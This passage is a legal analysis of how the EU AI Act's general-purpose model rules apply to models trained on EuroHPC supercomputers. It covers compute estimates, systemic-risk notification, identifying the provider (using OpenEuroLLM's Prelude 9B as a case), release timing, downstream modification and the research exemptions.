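The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, developers need to count only the active parameters, because using the total gives far too high a figure. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of compute as a measure of capability under the Act, lists complex architectures among the cases where compute is hard to estimate and calls for standard methods.

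Whether a model is dense or uses only some of its parameters for each token can decide whether a public frontier project comes under the systemic-risk rules. Suppose EuroHPC gave one of its awards for "open-frontier" models to a team planning 400 billion parameters. If the model were dense, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens. If it used only 40 billion parameters for each token, it could train on ten times as many tokens before reaching that threshold. An announcement that gives only the total number of parameters is therefore little help in working out which rules will apply.

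Where developers publish their token counts, outsiders can use this method without access to the machine's logs. It is also a check on the hardware method. If the two estimates differ by a factor of three, the utilisation figure is probably wrong or some of the chip-hours went to something other than the final model.

### Models trained on public machines

Several developers have trained language models on EuroHPC supercomputers and published enough detail to estimate the compute used. The parameter and token counts below are rounded from the developers' figures, and the compute is calculated from them using the formula for dense models. Apertus, a Swiss model trained on a comparable public computer outside EuroHPC, is included to show how much compute a publicly funded project has used.

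| Model | Developer | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | Sapienza University of Rome and partners | Leonardo | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1% |
| EuroLLM-9B | European consortium of universities and companies | MareNostrum 5 | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, a Latvian company | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 4% |
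| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% |
| ALIA-40b | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | Alps (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |

All six generate text and exceed 10^23 FLOP, so each meets the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. Minerva 7B only just exceeds the threshold, and its developers could perhaps argue that the difference is within the margin of error. A smaller version, Minerva 3B, was trained on about 660 billion tokens using roughly 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the threshold in the Commission's draft but well below the final one.

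None of the six models reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Even ALIA-40b, the closest of the five EuroHPC models, would need more than four times as much compute to reach it, so errors in the five models' published figures would hardly matter. Apertus is much closer, but it would stay below the threshold even if its true total were 30% higher than the estimate.

The size of a compute award is a poor substitute for measuring training compute, as TildeOpen shows. Tilde won two million chip-hours on LUMI in an earlier EU competition. LUMI's AMD chips have a peak speed of about 383 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, two million chip-hours would produce 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the estimate from parameters and tokens. Lower utilisation, trial runs and unused time could all explain the gap.

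Developers could reach the upper threshold sooner than the table suggests, because they are told in the guidelines to count the compute behind any existing weights they use as a starting point. If the developers of Apertus continued training the same model, they could add about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP before crossing the threshold. That is 2.6 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or between four and five days on a machine the size of JUPITER. Another team that built on Apertus could not start counting from zero either. Separate rules determine when someone who modifies another organisation's model becomes its provider.

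The EU's plans point towards larger models. The Council of the European Union wrote in its draft that the next generation of frontier models would probably need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the largest AI factories have. It also mentioned joint EU and national initiatives to develop foundation models, the large models on which others build. But neither the gigafactory law nor its competition for open-frontier models sets a target in FLOP. A project could win that competition and still use less than 10^25 FLOP, especially if it trains a mixture-of-experts model.

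### When a provider must notify

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its general-purpose model meets the systemic-risk condition or the provider learns that it will.

The second trigger can come before training begins. The Act's preamble says providers can know beforehand whether they will pass the threshold, because large runs take considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

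When a project uses public computing, it is fairly easy to reconstruct when its developers knew their model would cross a compute threshold, because they have to apply for chip-hours and someone has to approve them. Suppose the universities in the opening example apply for ten million H100-hours and plan to spend eight million on the final run. At 40% utilisation, that run would use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Before EuroHPC decides, they only hope to train such a model. Once they have the award and a training plan, they could hardly claim that they could not foresee the result. An award of the same size for many small experiments would not make such a model foreseeable.

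The notification duty falls on providers, so a ministry that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP purely for its own analysts may not have to notify. A winner of an open-frontier award has a much weaker case for delaying notification, because it has to release its model.

The notification can be short, but it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at that figure, including anything it had to approximate. A project spread over several machines would need records from each, and it would be sensible for the partners to agree before the first job starts on who will keep the running total.

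### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission treats this as a level that rises as the best models improve, so a provider whose model was trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP should have a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

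The provider has to supply the evidence. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises including details such as the architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. This route looks reasonable for a multilingual public model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that performs well below the leading commercial models. It would be more awkward for a project that won public computing time by promising a frontier model, because the project would have to argue that the model it built is not one.

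The Commission will still classify a model as having systemic risk if the provider argues that safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, make it harmless. The refusals may then help the provider meet its duties.

Contesting the presumption does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting those arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable.

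### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the high-impact class. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria: the number of parameters, dataset size, compute, and types of input and output. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

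This power partly corrects for a weakness in any compute threshold, since better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. It also means a public project cannot be sure of avoiding designation by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller models in the table seem unlikely to be designated for their capabilities. A widely adopted successor to Apertus would be a more plausible candidate.

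In such a case the extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. But if a provider passed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on capability or impact, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

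## Identifying the provider and the moment of release

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Lending the developer a supercomputer does not make the lender a provider, so for most models trained on EuroHPC machines the provider is the university, research centre or company named on the release. The provider is harder to identify when many partners release a model together, and it can be hard to tell whether a model shared with only a few selected recipients has been released at all.

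### The definition in Article 3(3)

The definition appears in *Article 3*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU left the definition unchanged when they adopted the AI Omnibus.

A provider can be "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". Universities, national research centres and ministries fit this description. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 23* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also mentions EU institutions, but only as providers or users of AI systems.

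The provider must develop the model or have it developed, so an organisation can be the provider without training the model itself. If a culture ministry pays a contractor to train a model of the national language and then publishes the weights as its own, the ministry, not the contractor, is the provider.

The provider must also place the model on the market "under its own name or trademark". This condition helps to identify the provider among a model's many contributors, such as data suppliers and students who write training code. The provider need not charge for the model, because the definition covers release "for payment or free of charge".

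A university that trains a model and publishes it under its own name therefore meets the definition of a provider. So does a national research centre that does the same, even if a government grant paid for all the work. A ministry can also become a provider without training anything, but it may not be one if it trains a model and keeps it in-house.

### Computing time, grants and commissions

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking supplies computing power and chooses who may use it. It does not develop the resulting models or publish them under its name, so it is not their provider. The same is true of a hosting site that keeps the machine running. Similarly, under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. The Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, so an organisation that merely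 passes on someone else's model has no separate role under the rules for models.

A hosting site can still be a provider for other reasons. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center hosts MareNostrum 5 and developed the Salamandra models on it. If the centre is the models' provider, that is because it built and released them, and the same would be true if it had rented the chips from a cloud company.

Grants work in much the same way. The Czech education ministry co-funds OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, according to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *The Ministry of Education will co-fund the building of a large AI* (2025). The project releases the models under its own name, and crediting the ministry on the download page would not change that.

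EuroHPC would become a provider if it ordered a model from a contractor and published it as a EuroHPC model. Its planned awards for "open-frontier" models come closer to this than an ordinary research allocation does, because EuroHPC requires the winner to release its model. But the winner still appears to be the provider as long as it designs the model and releases it under its own name. EuroHPC could become the provider instead if it wrote a detailed specification, took ownership of the weights and chose the brand, even if it still called the arrangement an award.

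### Who is the provider of an OpenEuroLLM model?

Large public models often come from consortia, for which the Act has no special rule. Under the guidelines, when different organisations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the coordinator is "usually" the provider. The consortium may be the provider instead, and the European Commission will decide case by case.

OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 partners, is a good test of how to identify the provider. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the partners, reports that the Commission has funded the project under the Digital Europe Programme since February 2025. The partners include four computing centres, which ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* names as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center,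 Cineca in Italy, CSC in Finland and SURF in the Netherlands.

On 2 December 2026 the consortium announced Prelude 9B, a language model trained on Leonardo, which Cineca hosts. Prelude has 9.095 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the 10^23 threshold. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes the project's earlier reference models, which had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 4 trillion tokens. Even the longer runs needed only about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so before Prelude it probably mattered little which partner was the provider.

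The Commission's usual rule points to Charles University as the provider. This would be slightly odd, because the Czech grant record, TA ČR's *Open European Family of Large Language Models*, describes the university's part as primarily coordination, management and administration. A provider needs to know what went into the training data and how the developers dealt with copyright. Charles University would have to get much of that information from its partners and would be answerable to the Commission if they were slow or wrong.

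Prelude's release points more towards the consortium. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* introduces it as the consortium's "first official model", and Hugging Face's *OpenEuroLLM* shows that the project has its own organisation account on the model-sharing site, under the name "openeurollm". Since the definition depends on whose name the model carries, this is reasonable evidence that the consortium is the provider. But grant consortia generally have no legal personality. Even if "other body" includes one, the Commission would still need to find somebody to answer its letters and pay any fine.

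Charles University seems the more likely provider, mainly because the Commission has said that it will usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. Neither AMD Silo AI's role as co-lead nor Cineca's operation of Leonardo obviously changes this, although Cineca could share responsibility as a partner if the consortium itself were the provider.

The partners could have made the provider easier to identify. One of them, the Alliance for Language Technologies, is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a type of body with its own legal personality. If the others had developed Prelude for the Alliance, and the Alliance had published the model under its own name, there would be little doubt that it was the provider. A simpler solution is for the partners to agree in writing which of them is the provider and to name it on the download page. Their agreement would not bind the Commission,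 but it would establish who is supposed to keep the records.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making available, in turn, means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission gives a list of examples in its guidelines, and these are the ones most relevant to publicly trained models:

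| What the developer does | A possible case |
|---|---|
| Uploads the weights to a public repository | A group of universities publishes its model for download |
| Offers access through an API, a connection for other software | A start-up charges for each query to its model |
| Copies the model onto a customer's own machines | A company installs its model at one bank |
| Puts the model inside its own chatbot or app | A university spin-off launches a tutoring app |
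| Uses the model internally, where this is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | A public agency sorts benefit claims with its own model |

Supplying a model to one customer is enough to place it on the market. If a developer supplies a bank in March and uploads the weights in June, it placed the model on the market in March.

The last example stretches the legal definition, since an agency using its own model is not obviously supplying it to anyone. A provider could contest the Commission's reading in court. Until someone does, a public body should not assume that keeping a model on its own servers puts it outside the Act.

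Developers also cannot avoid the model rules by releasing only a finished product. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service, then under the Act's preamble, the model also counts as placed on the market. If another company builds the system, the developer is normally the model provider and the other company is the system provider.

If a developer supplies its model only to customers outside the EU and one of them uses it in a product sold in the EU, the Commission will still treat the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer clearly and unequivocally excluded use on the EU market. If it did, the company that brought the product to the EU becomes the provider instead.

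#### Does a free academic release count?

Universities could object that putting weights online for other researchers is not a commercial activity. The Act uses that term, but the Commission's guidelines don't discuss it when they list uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law. Under the guide, a non-profit body can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies a product and what it intends.

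On that approach, a doctoral student who uploads one model to accompany a thesis has quite a good argument. OpenEuroLLM's is weaker because Charles University says the project aims to build models for "commercial, industrial and public services", several partners are companies, and Prelude's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use it commercially. Whether such a release can rely on a research exemption is a separate question.

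#### Which day was the release?

The relevant date is the date of first supply, which may be earlier than the announcement. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the release includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. A checkpoint of Prelude would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 1.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through the run. A project that puts such a checkpoint online months before the finished model may have released a general-purpose model without realising it.

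The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a later version does not count as a new model. OpenEuroLLM still plans to publish a version of Prelude trained to follow instructions. That would be an update to a model already on the market, and the provider would have to update its documentation. A larger model with its own pre-training run would be a new model.

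### Sharing with partners or public administrations only

Consortium partners often share unfinished models. If a group in Helsinki tests a checkpoint that another group trained in Bologna, it would be strange to say the model has been placed on the market, because the partners are still developing it together and nobody outside the project can use it.

The position changes when a partner starts using the model for its own business. Suppose a company in the consortium builds the weights into a product for its clients in March, three months before the public release. The company is then acting like any other customer, so the model has probably reached the market in March. The coordinator might therefore become a provider earlier than it had planned. The company might itself be the provider if it sold the model as its own. A consortium agreement should forbid use outside the project before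 the agreed release date, or at least require the partner to warn the coordinator.

Giving the weights to selected outsiders is riskier. The developer can limit who gets the model by having applicants describe their research on a form, but those who pass still receive it from the developer. The developer would have to rely on the non-commercial argument or on a research exemption.

It is less clear whether supplying a model only to public administrations places it on the market. A company that sells its model to ministries is engaging in ordinary commerce, so the model is on the market. But a national research centre might give ministries a model for free as part of its public duties, with no intention of offering it to anyone else. The centre could reasonably argue that this is not a commercial activity.

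The Act names public authorities as possible providers and covers free supply, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that legislators meant to include free supply of models between public bodies. The definition of a provider also covers AI systems, which a public authority can put into service without any commercial activity. The words "public authority" would therefore still have a purpose even if free supply between public bodies never counted as placing a model on the market.

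The Commission's examples are a bigger problem for the research centre. Administrations use AI in ways that affect people's rights, such as deciding who gets a permit, and the Commission counts even internal use of that kind. The centre is also likely to provide a working chat assistant, not just a file of weights. It would then be supplying an AI system built on its own model for use, and the preamble treats this as placing the model on the market. A preamble cannot override the Act's articles, so the centre could still argue otherwise, but it would be safer to prepare for the provider's duties. If the only recipients are armed forces, the defence exclusion may also apply.

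### When someone else modifies the model

Companies and agencies will often start from a publicly trained model and adapt it. The European Commission treats them as providers of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Prelude took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit for someone modifying it is about 1.8 × 10^23. Suppose a legal-technology company trains all of Prelude's parameters on another 300 billion tokens of contracts and court judgments. Using the same formula as before:

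**6 × 9.095 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP**

That is 3% of the original compute, so the company does not become the provider of a general-purpose model. If it used 4 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, and it would become the provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so for this type of training the company can just check whether it is using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Prelude the limit is about 3.3 trillion tokens, which 400 H100 chips could process in about 13 days at 40% utilisation.

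Anyone modifying a model who cannot find out or estimate its original training compute must instead use a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For a model of Prelude's size, the lower limit would allow training on only about 600 billion tokens. By publishing Prelude's parameter and token counts, OpenEuroLLM has let companies use more than five times as much compute to modify it without becoming providers.

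The one-third test can miss important changes. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude is a base model, not trained to follow instructions or behave safely. A company could turn it into a capable assistant with perhaps 1% of the original compute, and users might notice a far greater difference than they would after training on another 4 trillion tokens of web pages. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat that company as a provider. Its *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, since it presents the one-third figure as the specific condition and says most fine-tuning will stay below it.

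Renaming a modified model may also affect who is responsible for it. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible after a small modification, with a possible exception if the modifier releases the result under its own name or trademark. That exception would affect many companies, since renaming a fine-tuned model is normal practice. It looks doubtful, because the Commission's own test requires a significant change to the model, and a new name does not change what a model can do. A cautious company could keep "Prelude" in the name and state clearly what it changed.

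A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A company or agency that stays below the one-third limit can still have duties for what it builds. For example, a tax authority that fine-tunes Salamandra on 50 billion tokens and puts the resulting assistant into service is the provider of an AI system, though not of a new model under the Commission's test.

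The one-third test applies only to those who modify a model independently of its original provider. If an OpenEuroLLM partner fine-tunes Prelude on the consortium's behalf, its work is part of the original provider's development of the model. If the same partner fine-tunes Prelude for its own customers, it is a downstream modifier and has to do the one-third calculation itself.

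## Testing the research exemptions

A university that trains a general-purpose model on a EuroHPC machine has hardly any duties under the AI Act until someone outside the project gets the model. It can probably share the weights with other researchers who use them only for research without taking on more. Once it publishes the weights under a licence that lets businesses use them, it should expect to comply like any other provider, although the Act leaves some room for argument.

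Three provisions lead to this result. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made and used purely for science, Article 2(8) exempts work done before release, and Article 3(63) keeps unreleased research models out of the definition of a general-purpose model. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) argue that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) rely on boundaries between research and business, and between the laboratory and the real world, that modern AI research constantly crosses. Their paper, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, deals mostly with medical AI, but many of the problems they describe also affect language models.

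### Article 2(6): only for scientific research

Article 2(6), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full, exempts a system or model only if its "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. This has to be true both when the developer makes the model and when someone puts it "into service". Meszaros and colleagues work through the four possible combinations. Applied to language models, they look like this:

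| Developed only for research? | Used only for research? | A possible case | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A university trains a model to study how languages influence each other, and uses it for nothing else | Yes |
| Yes | No | The same university later runs its student helpdesk on the model | No |
| No | Yes | A start-up trains a model for a product, drops the product and keeps the model for experiments | Unclear |
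| No | No | A start-up trains a model for a product and sells it | No |

The start-up that drops its product fails the test as written, but there seems to be little reason to regulate its experiments. A university that buys a finished commercial system and uses it only for research is a clearer case. Under Recital 25, "any other AI system" used for research stays subject to the Act, so the university's use does not exempt the product.

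A model built for research does not meet the "sole purpose" requirement if it also has a commercial purpose, even a minor one. A general-purpose model can meet the requirement if research is the only reason for building it. For example, a group that wants to study how language models pick up gender stereotypes needs a model that can do many things, but it builds the model only for that research.

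The phrase "put into service" is harder to apply because the Act defines it only for AI systems, as supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use. Nobody can put a model on its own into service in that sense, yet Article 2(6) expressly covers models. The phrase could have its everyday meaning, so that a model enters service when people start using it, or it could mean that a model enters service only as part of a system. The everyday meaning seems better, because otherwise the exemption would have very little effect for models.

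Neither reading clearly covers publication. Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, while Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. A strict reader could conclude that a university loses the exemption as soon as it places its model on the market, even if it does so only for research. Meszaros and colleagues assume instead that Article 2(6) also covers systems and models released solely for research. Universities would benefit from that interpretation, since neither of the other two provisions helps them after release.

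*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so a model or the system built on it might be exempt without the other. Suppose a law faculty downloads Prelude, OpenEuroLLM's openly licensed model, and builds a tool on it purely to study legal reasoning. The tool could be exempt even if Prelude is not.

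The exemption also covers an exempt model's output, such as synthetic sentences generated for an experiment. A company that later trained a product on those sentences would still have to comply with the Act, because it would have made its own model for its own purpose.

Recital 109 is broader than Article 2(6). It would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on model providers, so a research purpose at either stage might be enough. Pistillo considers this incompatible with the article and cites a line of EU court judgments on the limits of recitals. A university can still use Recital 109 to support a generous reading of an unclear word, such as "service", but not to override a clear one, such as "sole".

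### Article 2(8): before release

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity", whatever its purpose, before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 25 confirms that this includes "product-oriented" research, so a company training a commercial chatbot on rented gigafactory chips gets the same protection as a university.

It is not obvious why the Act needs Article 2(8), because the duties on model providers begin when a model is placed on the market, and before that there seems to be nothing to exempt. Pistillo concludes that the provision follows the general rule on scope rather than making an exception to it. It may still reassure researchers, and it gives them an argument against any duty that seems to begin during development.

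The last sentence of Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory. The exemption still covers a research group that runs benchmarks on its model or has colleagues try to provoke harmful answers, but not one that connects the model to an essay-marking tool and tries it on real pupils.

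Marking essays is a high-risk use, so the group would have to follow the rules for testing high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, a test can last six months and may be extended by another six. A national authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Participants must give informed consent, and the group must be able to reverse or disregard the results.

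Laboratory testing is harder to distinguish from real-world testing when nobody sees the system's output. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a diagnostic system that sits silently in a hospital room and sends what it records back to the developer's laboratory. They think this could still be real-world testing, because the developer is testing the system for its intended purpose. A language model that drafts decisions in parallel with a permit office, without showing them to officials, would raise the same question. Meszaros and colleagues also warn that a developer could split one product into several systems, get approval to test a harmless component and keep the important models officially in the laboratory.

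Pistillo finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every stage of building a model, from early experiments through the main training run to later fine-tuning. The word "any" in the provision makes a broad reading more natural. It would be strange if the exemption covered small trial runs on a supercomputer but not the training run they prepare for.

### Article 3(63): not yet a general-purpose model

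The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased research model can therefore have all the necessary capabilities and still not legally be a general-purpose model. This exception affects only the rules for models, so researchers who put a system built on their model into service need Article 2(6) to keep that system outside the Act.

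Recital 97 adds that research, development or prototyping must be the "sole purpose" of using the model before release, a condition the article itself does not include. The difference could matter to a research group that runs experiments on an unreleased model and also lets the university press office write announcements with it. The group has a good case under the article's wording that the model is still outside the definition, but a weaker one under the recital's.

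### Does company research count as scientific?

The AI Act does not define scientific research, and other EU laws offer little guidance. *Mission without definition no more?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, traces the special treatment of scientific research in EU information law to a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights, but finds few formal definitions since. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions.

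That may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as part of a package of digital reforms. Wyber expects an agreed definition to become a reference point for other EU laws. It would not automatically apply to the AI Act, but a company would cite it if it supported the company's case.

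The GDPR's preamble is favourable to companies because it interprets scientific research broadly, to include applied research, technological development and "privately funded research". The AI Act's preamble is less favourable because Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research. Product-oriented research gets the exemption that applies before release, but not the one that covers finished models in use.

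To find the boundary, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Research on products and processes can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo draws two possible tests from this: the scale of the work and its purpose.

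Scale would be a poor test of whether work on public supercomputers is research. Training a model on thousands of chips exceeds "laboratory scale", but so does the Large Hadron Collider, which Pistillo gives as a counterexample. EuroHPC bought its machines partly so that scientists could do work too large for a laboratory. A test based on size alone would also cast doubt on whether a climate simulation is research.

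Judging by purpose works better, at least for clear cases. Pistillo's examples of scientific research include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden backdoor, so they can study it. Another is interpretability research, which studies what the calculations inside a model do. Getting more work out of the same chips, or fixing weaknesses in a company's existing products, would be product-oriented.

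Many projects fall between these cases. A university might use EuroHPC time to test a cheaper way of training models and publish the method, and a company might use the method in a product within months. Meszaros and colleagues suggest judging a project by whether the activity itself is exclusively scientific research, and treating the organisation's public or private status only as an indication. On that approach, a company laboratory that trains a backdoored model and publishes what it learns has a better claim to the exemption than a university department preparing a tutoring app for its spin-off.

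### What a research grant shows

A grant or an allocation of computing time is some evidence of a research purpose, but it does not show that research was the only purpose. EuroHPC also gives computing time to small companies for commercial innovation, and a funder may support a project because it expects businesses to use the results.

Meszaros and colleagues describe how public funding can work against the exemption. Funders often require researchers to share their findings, including with industry, and some only fund projects that have a company as a partner. To satisfy its funder, a university could therefore promise that European firms will benefit from its model. That promise could later be cited against the university if it claims that its purpose was purely scientific.

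A regulator would probably learn more from the following than from the name of the funding programme:

- **The application.** It may give a research question, or it may give a list of industries that will adopt the model.
- **The consortium agreement.** Partners who have already divided up the commercial rights plainly expect commercial use.
- **The licence.** A university that allows commercial use has at least accepted it.
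- **How the project describes the model.** A download page that recommends a model for customer service is awkward evidence for a claim of pure science.

OpenEuroLLM meets these criteria poorly, because its stated aims, its company partners and Prelude's licence all suggest commercial use. The consortium also publishes a good deal of research, but research does not appear to be its sole purpose.

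A winner of one of EuroHPC's planned awards for open-frontier models would have an even weaker case for a research exemption, because it would know from the start that it had to release the model to businesses as well as scientists.

### One university model at three stages

Suppose a university, with no company involved, uses a EuroHPC research allocation to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. It wants to study how models learn the grammar of languages with little written text. Training takes about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and far below the threshold for systemic risk.

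Article 2(8) exempts the training, and under Article 3(63) the model is not yet a general-purpose model. The university does not need a scientific purpose or permission from the AI Office. It would still be wise to record where the training text came from, because it will have to summarise that text if it publishes the model, and the list would be hard to reconstruct two years later.

**Sharing with other researchers.** The university now sends the weights to linguists at five other universities, who agree to use them only for research. If these linguists are partners in the project, sharing the weights is probably still part of development. If they are outsiders, the university may have supplied the model for the first time, and the exemptions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) may no longer apply.

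Article 2(6) should help here. The university built the model for research and the recipients use it for research, so the only serious doubt is whether "put into service" can include this kind of sharing. A written restriction to research use and a record of who received the weights both make the university's case much stronger. The university should also ask what each recipient plans to do, because a linguist in a company's product team may be doing product-oriented research.

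One of the five might ignore the agreement and build a translation service. The Act does not address this. It would be harsh to hold the breach against a university that had imposed sensible restrictions and objected when it found out, but a university that knew and did nothing would have trouble arguing that the model's sole purpose was research.

**Open publication.** Finally, the university puts the weights online under a licence that lets anyone use them for anything. Its purpose may not have changed, since publication lets other scientists check the results and many researchers would regard it as part of doing science properly.

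But the university has now also supplied the model to every business that wants it. Pistillo quotes Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023, before the Act was final, that a public release is unlikely to have research as its "sole purpose". This reading seems more likely, because the opposite one would let any developer avoid the model rules by describing its release as a contribution to science.

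The university could instead publish the weights under a licence that allows only research. That would make its claim of a scientific purpose more plausible, but it would probably lose the Act's relief for open-source models, since a research-only licence is not an open-source licence in the usual sense. If the research exemption then turned out not to apply, the university would have more duties than under an ordinary open licence.

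An open licence may be the safer choice for this model. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, which a well-organised research group can manage. The decision would be harder for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because the provider would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

If a spin-off company later turns the research model into a product, the exemption cannot cover the product. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model would also lose its exemption retroactively. Article 2(6) does not require that, and it would be unfair to penalise the university for years of genuine research because someone later found a use for the result. But the date when the university's plans changed would matter, and the university might have to prove it.

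### Models used only inside the organisation

Some developers never release their models and use them only in their own work. The text of Article 2(1) suggests that the model rules do not apply to them, because those rules cover providers who place a model on the market. Pistillo argues that internal use can nevertheless bring a model under the Act:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use".
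2. Staff rarely work with a bare model. They use it through a system that gives it an interface, tools and access to files.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The rules for models therefore apply too, unless the developer made and uses the model solely for scientific research.

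Pistillo also argues that developers often keep their most capable models to themselves, at least for a while. If the Act covered simple internal systems but not the powerful general-purpose models inside other internal systems, it would therefore leave more worrying products unregulated than the ones it covered.

Pistillo argues that a company using an internal system abroad could come under the Act if its staff in the EU use the output. If so, a foreign company that trains a model at a European gigafactory would not necessarily avoid the Act by running the model in its home country.

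The argument about systems is persuasive, because the Act expressly mentions a provider's own use. The step from systems to models is weaker, because it comes only from a recital. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of Recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article, so an opponent can reasonably make the same objection to this use of Recital 97. Pistillo answers that a recital may help to interpret an article, and "placing on the market" does need some interpretation.

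Recital 97 also contains an exception that narrows the argument considerably. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but does not account for it when concluding that internal deployment generally triggers the Act.

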